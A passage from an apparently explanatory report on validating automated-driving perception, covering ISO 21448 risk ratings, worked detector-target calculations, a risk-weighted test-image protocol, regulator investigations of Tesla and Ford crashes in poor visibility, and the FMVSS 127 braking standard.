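|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How often, or for how much of the driving time, the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous | E0: practically never | E4: almost every drive, or over 10% of the time |
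| Controllability | Whether the driver or others involved can prevent the harm | C0: controllable in general | C3: fewer than 90% of people could prevent it |

For a failure of both headlamps on an unlit road, an engineer might choose S3 because the car could kill someone, E3 because such roads make up 1% to 10% of driving time, and C2 because at least 90% of drivers could stop safely. A table in the standard assigns this combination integrity level B. The worst ratings on all three scales give level D, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one.

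Some ratings are based on data. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how to estimate severity from the change in speed during a collision, using crash statistics to predict injuries. Rating exposure requires more judgement because the result depends on how narrowly the engineer describes the situation. Driving at night may be rated E4, while driving at night in rain past a man in a dark coat may be rated E1. An engineer who splits one situation into many narrow ones can therefore lower each exposure rating without reducing the actual risk.

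ISO 21448 has no integrity levels. According to Betschinske and colleagues, developers may drop a hazardous behaviour from the analysis only if each hazard it creates is controllable in general or harmless. Exposure is not a criterion, so developers cannot drop a behaviour at this stage just because it is rare. How often it occurs matters later, when developers compare the remaining risk with the acceptance criteria.

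The standard also adds a fourth factor, occurrence, which is the probability of encountering a triggering condition during operation. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the standard describes this factor without formally defining it. The standard also reuses a definition of exposure that refers to failures, although nothing has failed. They propose definitions that separate occurrence from exposure. If a car brakes for a road sign that it mistakes for a vehicle, occurrence concerns the sign, and exposure the driver following too closely behind.

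For a missed pedestrian, the two factors overlap. The network can miss a pedestrian only if one is there, and the pedestrian's presence in the car's path also makes the miss dangerous. An engineer who includes the probability of meeting a pedestrian in both factors counts that probability twice and underestimates the risk.

Controllability also changes with automation, because no driver has to be watching at Level 3 and above. Putze and colleagues suggest counting the system's ability to avoid the harm as well, since it has taken over much of the driver's task.

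### From an acceptance criterion to a detector target

An acceptance criterion needs a benchmark, such as requiring that the system prevent more harm than it causes or that it be at least as safe as existing systems. In an example from ISO 21448, unintended emergency braking must occur no more often than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions, and can then add a safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues note that this comparison is strict in one respect, because not every unnecessary braking leads to a collision.

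A validation target turns the criterion into something testers can measure. ISO gives the example of an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. For a car that might fail to brake for pedestrians, the route to a target for the detector could look like this, with invented numbers:

1. Acceptance criterion: at most 0.5 serious injuries to pedestrians per million hours of driving.
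2. Limit on the hazardous behaviour: 80% of failures to brake end in a collision, and half of the collisions cause a serious injury. The car may therefore fail to brake 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 1.25 times per million hours.
3. Validation target: about 2.4 million hours of representative driving without such a failure, for 95% confidence.
4. Detector target: the car meets 0.2 crossing pedestrians per hour, or 200,000 per million hours. If every failure to brake comes from the detector, it may cause one at 1.25 / 200,000 of the crossings, or 6.25 in a million.

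The standard does not prescribe a confidence level for the third step, so engineers choose one. Raising it from 63% to 99% makes the required drive 4.6 times as long.

The fourth step also makes a shorter test possible. The failure rate is the number of crossings per hour multiplied by the probability of failure at a crossing, and testers can measure the two separately. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets its target takes about 480,000 crossings without a failure. That takes the same 2.4 million hours on ordinary roads with 0.2 crossings per hour, but only 24,000 hours on streets with 20 crossings per hour. Confidence in the combined rate is somewhat lower because both estimates can be wrong, so testers need higher confidence in each.

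But busy streets usually have lamps, so a detector could pass all 480,000 crossings there and still miss people on unlit roads. Patel and Jung observe that the standard's example of such a statistical argument assumes a single environment and does not specify what holds in another. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) accordingly calls for requirements that vary with the scenario and cover detection range, timing and uncertainty.

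### Adding up the conditions

Salay and colleagues calculate the risk from a perception error in a given driving situation as a product of three probabilities: that the situation arises, that a hazardous misperception occurs in it, and that a crash follows. A hazardous misperception is a pattern of errors long or serious enough to make the car behave dangerously. They then split its probability by perception condition, such as darkness or rain:

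P(misperception | situation) = Σ P(condition | situation) · P(misperception | situation, condition)

The conditions must not overlap, and a "nominal" condition covers everything that the others leave out.

Suppose the car that meets 0.2 crossing pedestrians per hour encounters 5% of them on dark, unlit roads and the rest by day. The probability of a hazardous misperception is one in a million by day and one in ten thousand in the dark.

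- Day: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.000001 = 0.19 per million hours
- Dark: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 1.00 per million hours

The total is 1.19 per million hours, or one in about 840,000 hours, and darkness accounts for 84% of it. The car just meets the limit of 1.25 from the previous example.

The result depends heavily on the 5%.

| Share of crossings on dark, unlit roads | Hazardous misperceptions per million hours | Share due to darkness |
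|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 9% |
| 1% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 5% | 1.19 | 84% |
| 10% | 2.18 | 92% |
| 20% | 4.16 | 96% |

A rough exposure figure is enough to set priorities here, because darkness is the bigger problem at any share above about 1%. Showing that the car is safe requires a more precise figure, because if the true share is 6% instead of 5%, the total rises to 1.39 and the car no longer meets the limit.

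Engineers also have to measure exposure as the condition's share of the situation being analysed, not of all driving. Darkness might make up 20% of driving time but only 5% of pedestrian crossings, because fewer people are out. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat lighting as independent of whether a car is turning at an intersection, but they warn that rain and slippery roads tend to occur together.

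### A case study with a stopped car

Salay and colleagues applied the method to a lidar detector in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Their analysis and simulation showed that interrupting braking for about half a second, or five frames, could cause a crash. The tracking software keeps tracking an object through eight missed frames and drops it at the ninth, so they counted 14 or more misses during an approach of up to 55 frames as hazardous. They separated approaches in crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others.

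| | Crowded scenes | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| Test frames | 67 | 1,479 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Resulting limit on hazardous misperceptions per approach | 2.06 in 1,000 | 1.15 in 100,000 |

When each type of scene is weighted by its share, crowded scenes account for 89% of the total limit of about one in 10,000 approaches, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them. Their limit is high because they had only 67 test frames, and requiring 14 misses magnifies the difference. If the measured miss rates replaced the limits, crowded scenes would account for less than 1% of the total. A large risk in such a calculation can therefore be a reason to collect more data before changing the detector.

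A total of one hazardous misperception in 10,000 approaches could still mean a crash every 5,000 kilometres, because the case study assumes a stopped car every 500 metres. The total may also be too low, because the calculation treats misses in successive frames as independent, which Salay and colleagues consider wrong for unusual-looking cars. If the detector consistently missed one car in a thousand, those misses alone would be ten times the calculated limit.

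### Choosing test images by risk

Full calculations like these need probabilities that a team may not have. In August 2026, Hüger proposed a simpler protocol, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), for deciding which test images to examine first. Each slice of the data receives a weight:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

Detectability is how easily the system should cope with the condition. Overreliance is the risk that a good average score leads people to trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of all slices it belongs to, plus an optional term for signs of uncertainty or poor image quality. Testers then examine the images with the highest scores.

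A language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, suggested slices, and Hüger reduced them to six that simple software could recognise. The experiment used 1,000 images from the Zenseact dataset and compared three ways of choosing 200 of them: at random, by a rule of thumb, and by RISC score.

| Slice | Weight | Images among all 1,000 | Among 200 random images | Among 200 chosen by RISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
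| Pedestrian close to or behind a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 122 |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 21 |

Hüger then ran a small camera detector, YOLOv8n, on the chosen images. An image counted as a discovery if it belonged to at least one slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Discoveries made up 34.0% of the random images, 35.0% of those chosen by the rule of thumb and 98.5% of those chosen by RISC.

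Most of this gain comes from how a discovery was defined. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no slice and had a score of zero, so they could not count as discoveries however many pedestrians the detector missed. A random sample could therefore be expected to reach at most about 37%. About 73 of the 200 random images could have counted, and 68 did, a success rate of roughly 93%. RISC reached 98.5%, but every image it chose could count. A fairer test would have counted missed pedestrians in all images or drawn the random sample only from the 366 images with a nonzero score.

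The detector missed 95.5% of the annotated pedestrians in the random sample and 87.3% in the images chosen by RISC, so misses were easy to find in either set. The rate was probably lower for RISC because the protocol used a detector's output to identify its slices of small pedestrians, crowds and pedestrians near vehicles. An image in which that detector found nobody could not enter any of these slices, so the selection tended to pass over images in which it had missed everyone. Hüger acknowledges that the labels may share the weaknesses of the detector under test.

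No selection method could have helped with night driving, because there were only two night images and RISC chose both. Even if the detector had found every pedestrian in them, two successes would rule out only failure rates above about 78%. RISC left out all three glare images because more than 200 others scored higher, whereas the rule of thumb included them. Hüger suggests reserving places for each slice in future.

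The weights are hard to check because the paper explains them in words but gives no ratings for the four factors. Glare and blur received low weights because they were less common in the 1,000 images. This treats a condition's frequency in the dataset as its exposure, so a condition that the fleet seldom recorded would look less important.

The most useful part of the protocol may be its rule that a report must state thin coverage beside the result. For this experiment, a report could give the miss rate of 87.3% and add that the data include two night images and none with glare, so they support no conclusion about either condition. The rule sets no minimum number of images, but the zero-failure bound could be used to set one.

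### Disputes about the ratings

Exposure is difficult to measure because nobody keeps records of most conditions. Weather services can supply the frequency of rain, and Salay and colleagues suggest using sales statistics to estimate how common each car colour is. No similar source exists for how often people in dark coats cross unlit roads. If engineers assume a figure instead, that assumption can determine how conditions rank by risk.

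In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) shortened the range of a robot's lidar in steps and calculated the risk at each range. The robot behaved hazardously in none of the tests at 45 metres or more, in two-thirds at 30 metres, and in all of them at 20 and 15 metres. The calculated risk was highest at 20 metres. It was nearly three times the risk at 15 metres, almost entirely because the formula used for the assumed probabilities makes each step down in range about 2.7 times less likely than the one before. Probabilities based on local fog records could put the risks in a different order.

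Exposure also depends on how the system drives. A car that avoids unlit roads meets fewer pedestrians on them. Salay and colleagues make the same point about a car that avoids busy roads because its detector handles them poorly. Exposure figures from human drivers or an earlier model may therefore be wrong for a new one.

Severity and exposure can also be linked. Unlit roads often have higher speed limits, so a missed pedestrian there is more likely to die. Suppose a hazardous misperception is fatal in 10% of cases by day and 40% in the dark. In the worked example, this gives 0.42 deaths per million hours. An engineer who multiplies the total of 1.19 by the average severity over all crossings, 11.5%, gets only 0.14. This estimate is too low because most misperceptions happen in the dark, where they are more often fatal.

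Multiplying ratings instead of measured values causes another problem. Ratings such as 1, 2 and 3 give an order, but a severity of 3 is not necessarily three times as bad as a severity of 1. Suppose glare has severity 3 and exposure 1, while rain has severity 2 and exposure 2. Rain ranks higher, with 4 points against 3. If the team decides to rate the worst injuries 10 instead of 3, glare ranks higher, with 10 points against 4, even though the road conditions are the same. ISO 26262 uses a table instead of multiplying, though the table also reflects a judgement about how the scales trade off. Hüger's formula multiplies its factors, so its weights have a clear meaning only if each factor has a meaningful scale.

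These objections matter more when engineers argue that a car is safe enough than when they decide what to test first. A wrong test priority wastes time, and later tests may reveal the mistake, but a wrong exposure estimate in the final safety argument can put an unsafe car on the road.

### Conditions nobody has identified

Engineers cannot weigh a condition that is missing from their list. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that developers will probably never find every unknown hazardous scenario. The scenarios they miss are part of the residual risk.

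Salay and colleagues reserve part of the risk budget for hazardous situations that the analysis has missed. They give the example of a list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles in the United States. The remaining 0.6% could be a basis for the reserve, if crashes of automated cars resemble those of human drivers. But this reserve covers unknown traffic situations, not unknown perception conditions. A pedestrian in reflective strips who crosses the road is an ordinary situation on such a list, and the analysis would include her clothing in the "nominal" condition. If the test data contain nobody dressed like her, the nominal miss rate will not show whether the system tends to miss such pedestrians.

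Long test drives do not require a list of triggering conditions, because testers count hazardous behaviour whatever its cause. If the drives are representative, the zero-failure bound is therefore an upper limit on the combined risk from all conditions, including unidentified ones. It does not identify those conditions.

Statistics can also help estimate how much a search has missed. If a condition occurs in one drive in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000 independent drives. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Hauer and others that uses this kind of reasoning to judge whether a set of recordings contains every type of scenario that occurs above a certain frequency.

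Conditions that are each very rare can be much more common together. If 1,000 different conditions each occur in one drive in a million, together they affect one drive in 1,000, but 30,000 drives would reveal only about 30 of them. Fixing those 30 would reduce the number of affected drives by only 3%.

The Good–Turing estimate, a method from general statistics, approximates the probability that the next incident will have a trigger not yet seen. If a fleet has recorded 500 incidents, engineers have identified the trigger of each, and ten triggers appeared exactly once, that probability is about 10/500, or 2%. The estimate requires independent incidents and consistent names for the triggers. It also leaves out missed detections that nobody noticed, which may be common in the dark.

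Czarnecki and Salay propose a measure that does not depend on incidents. A second network learns to reconstruct the training images, and it reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly when the car is in operation. The frequency of poor reconstructions indicates how often the car encounters something new. This can reveal a gap in the training data, but it does not measure risk, because the detector may handle a strange image well and fail on one that looks familiar.

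### Can validation take less driving?

Millions of hours of flawless test driving are so expensive that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving. Some, such as splitting a failure into a trigger and a response, appear above. The table lists five others.

| Approach | How it could reduce driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | A shorter drive is enough | The evidence becomes weaker |
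| Sequential testing | Testers evaluate the results as they arrive and can continue after a failure | It seldom shortens a drive without failures |
| Extreme value analysis | Near misses help to predict the rate of failures | There is no agreed way to choose the measure of a near miss |
| Replaying old recordings | New software runs on earlier drives | A new camera or mounting position changes the images |
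| Scenario-based testing | Simulations and track tests replace some road driving | There is no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

In an ordinary test, testers must start again after a failure, because extending the drive would give an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. A sequential test accounts for that extra chance, so testers can keep driving after a failure. But if they allow a 1% chance of passing an unacceptable system, a sequential test can be shorter than the shortest ordinary test only if they also accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a good system.

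Extreme value analysis could further reduce the amount of test driving needed. Testers record how close the car comes to a failure, such as its smallest distance to another vehicle, and fit a curve to the most extreme values. They use the curve to estimate the probability of a collision, even if none occurred. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues cite, this gave results consistent with crash statistics and needed far less driving than the ordinary test. The method may work less well for rare perception failures. Near misses on lit streets come mostly from traffic and late braking, so a curve fitted to them may not predict what happens when the detector misses a person in the dark.

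Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing and that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. The problem is greatest for automated driving. With no driver watching the road, more failures lead to harm, so the car must fail less often, and showing that it does takes a longer test drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. That amount is feasible, but it cannot by itself show the lower failure rate that Level 3 requires.

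## What is done about a known triggering condition

Once tests confirm that a car fails to detect people in dark clothes on unlit roads, its developers have five main options. None fully solves the problem alone, so developers may have to combine options.

| Measure | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the condition from the ODD | The function is unavailable when people may want it | The car must recognise the condition, and drivers may use the function anyway |
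| Slow down | Longer journeys, and a risk that faster traffic hits the car from behind | The safe speed depends on clothing and lighting that the car cannot know in advance |
| Add light or other sensors | Hardware, and rules for conflicting readings | Conditions that impair all the sensors |
| Collect data and retrain | Recording, annotation and a new round of tests | Images that contain too little information |
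| Detect the degraded state, then hand over or stop | False alarms and interruptions | The check may rely on the same poor images, and the driver may react too late |

### Avoiding the dark or driving more slowly

Excluding a condition is easiest when the car can detect it without its cameras. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped motorways and uses GPS to check where the car is. A car could similarly use its position and the height of the sun to switch a function off on unlit roads at night. A cloud of dust that a truck has just raised is harder to exclude because it isn't on any map.

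Excluding darkness would defeat the purpose of pedestrian AEB, because the system would be unavailable when people most need it.

Driving more slowly shortens the distance the car needs to stop. If the network first detects a pedestrian at distance d, the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the same half-second delay (t) and braking of 7 metres per second squared (a) as before, this gives:

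| First detection | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 32 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h |
| 40 m | 74 km/h |
| 80 m | 109 km/h |

Halving the detection distance from 40 to 20 metres lowers the safe speed by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. In a city, slowing down can therefore make up for a fairly large loss of detection distance. If a car's network first detects a man in a dark coat at 15 metres, the safe speed is 41 km/h. That is tolerable on a street with a limit of 50, but too slow on a country road where everyone else is doing 100, and many drivers there would press the accelerator.

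The speed calculation has to use the detection distance for the pedestrians who are hardest to see. A car that sets its speed by the average detection distance will be driving too fast to stop for pedestrians who are less visible than average.

### More light and more sensors

High beams are the cheapest source of extra light, but they dazzle other drivers. In the IIHS tests, neither of the two failing vehicles became reliable with high beams on.

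The evidence for adding a second type of sensor is stronger. In the nuScenes and DarkDriving comparisons described earlier, models that also used lidar or radar scored far higher on dark scenes than camera-only models.

These scores do not show whether a car will brake, because braking also depends on how the software combines data from the sensors. Suppose that at night a camera misses 30% of obstacles and a radar misses 10%, independently of each other.

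| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 3% | Nearly all the false alarms of both sensors |
| Brake only if both report it | 37% | Only those that both sensors raise together |

If the software requires the camera and radar to agree before the car brakes, the car misses more obstacles than it would with the camera alone. Developers still have a reason to require agreement, because braking hard for a bridge or a road sign is also dangerous. A better rule would give the radar more weight when the camera's view is poor, but the car would have to detect when that happens.

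### More night images

Retraining costs less per car than a new sensor, and it can work if the night images contain enough information. The BDD100K and DarkDriving experiments showed that the mix of training data affects performance at night, but neither measured how many more pedestrians a current car would detect if its developers added night recordings.

Targeted collection means looking for recordings that resemble the failures. If the network misses people in dark coats on unlit roads, another thousand recordings of lit shopping streets may barely improve it. The recordings that would help are also the hardest to annotate.

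Retraining a network to perform better at night may make it worse at something else, so developers have to repeat the tests for other conditions as well as for night.

### Noticing that the view is poor

Degradation detection has to establish how far away a pedestrian would still be detectable, even when the road is empty and an object detector has nothing to detect. Software might estimate this distance from the share of white pixels, the sharpness of edges or the distance at which lane markings disappear. It can then warn the driver, slow the car or end automated driving.

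The warning has to come early. Suppose a car enters thick dust at 100 km/h and needs one second to recognise the problem. The driver then takes two seconds to respond, which is the average the NTSB cites from a simulator study for drivers who had just looked away from the road for more than 1.6 seconds. Those drivers were steering the car themselves, so someone who has left the driving to an assistant may well take longer. In three seconds the car covers 83 metres, and braking adds another 55. The driver can therefore avoid a stopped vehicle only if it is at least 138 metres away when the car enters the dust. If the car braked by itself as soon as it recognised the problem, 83 metres would be enough.

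A check that uses the same camera as the perception network can fail for the same reason. An evenly dark image may show an empty road or a road with a man in black on it. If developers trained the check on few dusty scenes, it may treat dust as an ordinary pale background. Some signals do not depend on the camera, such as the time of day, a light sensor reading, or a radar detection of a vehicle where the camera shows nothing. A map can also help, for instance if it shows a large sign 80 metres ahead that the camera does not pick up.

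False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose the view is too poor in 1% of driving minutes, and the check detects 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds are false. Drivers will learn to ignore the warnings, and the manufacturer will be tempted to make them rarer or less intrusive.

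The right response to the warning depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 or Level 3 system can ask the driver to take over, but a car without a driver has to stop. It needs a usable view of the hard shoulder to reach it, and if it stops in the lane, it becomes a stationary obstacle that other cars must detect on a dark road.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

US regulators are investigating such a check in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and it added degradation detection to its cars through a software update.

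NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is usually the last stage before a recall or the closing of the case. By then it covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

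In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla apparently expected no effect on the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency has doubts about the updated version too.

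The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. A developer that does not label crashes by visibility cannot tell how often poor visibility causes harm, which is also the problem with unlabelled test images.

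On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests for records. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) reads in parts like a checklist for this kind of system. Among other things, the agency wants to know:

- how long the system takes to recognise a poor view after the obstruction first appears, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage
- which conditions it cannot recognise at all
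- how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training, validation and test data contain
- how many false positives and false negatives it produces, and at what threshold
- what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime

The agency also asked Tesla about 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that has little reason to watch more closely in fog.

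Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and no recall or other outcome seems to have followed so far. Electrek's highly critical article *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

The investigation provides little information about ordinary darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as particles in the air or light sources that stop the system from classifying objects. A footnote adds that the vehicle may clear "general rain and darkness" with its wipers and headlights. This is a reasonable way to limit an investigation, but low beams clear the darkness for only a few dozen metres, which is less than a car needs to stop from 100 km/h.

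### Two Fords and the stopped cars they hit

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 are more directly relevant to darkness. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise switched on hit a stationary car at night. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
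| Speed | 75 mph (120 km/h) | 72 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph (113 km/h) | 45 mph (72 km/h), in a work zone |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Driver | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone |
| Braking by driver or system | None recorded | None recorded |

Unlike the Teslas, these cars had radar. The Philadelphia car recorded more data, which show that its camera system detected no threat. Its combined radar and camera system registered the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from the radar alone, and with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. Even full braking for 0.4 seconds would have reduced the impact speed by no more than about 14 km/h.

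Ford had also chosen not to have the cruise control respond to stationary vehicles at high speed, because radar can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. The NTSB gives the limit as 65 mph (105 km/h), while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives it as 62 mph (100 km/h). Automatic emergency braking had no such limit, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary car under conditions like these.

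In ISO 21448 terms, the cut-off in the cruise control is an insufficiency of specification, and the camera's failure to detect the car looks like a performance insufficiency. As far as anyone knows, everything worked as built, even though three people died. Ford's response is consistent with this. A spokesperson noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

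How much the darkness contributed is less clear. NHTSA concludes that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night "appear to be factors", but does not separate the effects of speed and darkness. In San Antonio, street lamps lit all the lanes, and at least some of the stopped car's rear lights were probably on. The cruise control would not have responded to the stopped car at that speed in daylight either. Separating the two causes would require repeating the approach at the same speed by day and by night, and the NTSB ran no such tests.

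The evidence about speed is stronger. The NTSB concludes that at the work zone's limit of 45 mph, the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or to reduce the impact. An attentive driver would also have had the stopped car in view for almost eight seconds instead of five. Yet drivers could leave off the car's speed assistance, which reads the posted limit, or set it up to 20 mph above that limit. The NTSB has asked Ford to make speed assistance stricter and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also wants federal guidelines for maximum speeds based on what such a system can do.

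Handing control to the driver would have been a weak safeguard in either crash. The San Antonio driver received two distraction alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash, but a brief glance at the road could reset the timer. In Philadelphia, the monitoring camera classified the driver as looking ahead, although she was probably looking at a phone held in front of her.

NHTSA's own investigation reached the engineering-analysis stage in January 2025 and covers about 129,000 Mach-Es. The agency was still collecting records in June, when it sent Ford the *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). No recall or closure appears to have followed, although the 18 months Electrek calls typical have passed.

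### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Tesla's main argument against radar is that two sensors can give conflicting readings. According to 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, Musk argues that these conflicts confuse the system and that the ambiguity is a greater risk than relying on one type of sensor. This is a weak source, an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site. Tesla reportedly developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but gave it up because it made the overall signal noisier.

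The Philadelphia crash shows that radar and camera can conflict in practice. The radar reported something that the camera did not, and the car drove on. The crash is a poor argument for removing the radar, since a car with only that camera would have had even less to act on. The rule for settling the disagreement failed, and the detection came far too late.

Tesla's other response is to make better use of the cameras. According to NHTSA, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw values instead of a processed image. That could help, because image processing can discard differences in the brightest and darkest areas. But it cannot recover detail from a pixel that has reached its capacity or restore contrast that fog has removed before the light reaches the lens, so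 "eliminates" is hard to believe as a general claim. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for an assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

The agency has also asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. The document is not public, so its title proves little. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by Electrek, says Musk once conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar existed.

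Crash counts cannot settle the dispute. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes with Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Much of this gap may come from differences in how manufacturers learn of crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later. A fair comparison would require crash rates per kilometre in glare, fog or darkness for similar cars with and without radar, which no manufacturer has published.

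On physical grounds, a second type of sensor should help in fog and darkness, provided the software uses it. Tesla can reasonably reply that most driving is in conditions where its cameras work well, and that its cars might do better on an average over all driving, though that average would be little evidence of how they perform in fog.

### A braking standard that includes the dark

Investigations begin after people have been hurt, but a standard can set minimum requirements beforehand. In May 2024, the United States adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) for automatic emergency braking. It applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris,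 Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

| Obstacle | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) | Avoid it completely |
| Vehicle ahead, at 62 to 90 mph (100 to 145 km/h) | Brake automatically, with no set reduction in speed |
| Pedestrian, at up to 45 mph (73 km/h) | Brake automatically, by day and in darkness |

The tests with a vehicle ahead cover a stationary vehicle, a slower-moving one and a braking one. The pedestrian tests include someone who steps out from behind an obstruction. The NTSB notes that the requirements also apply at night with low beams. It says the car must avoid hitting the pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph, while Harris and colleagues mention only that it must brake.

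The stricter reading, if it is right, is demanding. Stopping from 73 km/h takes about 40 metres under the usual assumptions. That is nearly the average distance at which Hyzer's observers responded to a dark-clothed pedestrian on the better-lit side of the road.

Soon after the rule appeared, the manufacturers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it. In Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in the obstructed pedestrian test and denied the other requests. The association's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold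 since February while the new administration reviews the rule.

In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years, which would move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Harris and colleagues note that the 2029 deadline stands unless the department adopts the change, and it still stood in April 2026.

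A fixed test of this kind applies to cheap cars as well as expensive ones, and manufacturers can no longer sell a braking system that works only by day. In Philadelphia, the standard would have required a car travelling at the posted 45 mph to avoid the stopped vehicle completely.

At the speeds the two Fords were travelling, the standard requires only that the brakes engage. The NTSB calculated the possible benefit for a car that can just stop from 62 mph, which has to start braking about 45 metres before the obstacle. If it starts braking at the same point from 74 mph, it hits the obstacle at about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury falls from about 76% to less than 1%. But a car that braked only in the last few metres would also comply with the standard.

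The larger limit is that a fixed test covers only the conditions its designers chose. The standard's night tests do not show what a car does in glare, in fog or in front of someone wearing reflective strips. The Honda CR-V earned a good rating in IIHS's standard night test but failed with the strips. Repeating a test does not help much either. Twenty flawless runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than about 14% of the time in that one situation.

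Kidd and Spivey recommend varying the dummy's clothing. A regulator could go further and choose the clothing, lighting and walking speed at random for every test. Manufacturers would probably object, because they could no longer be certain beforehand that a car would pass.
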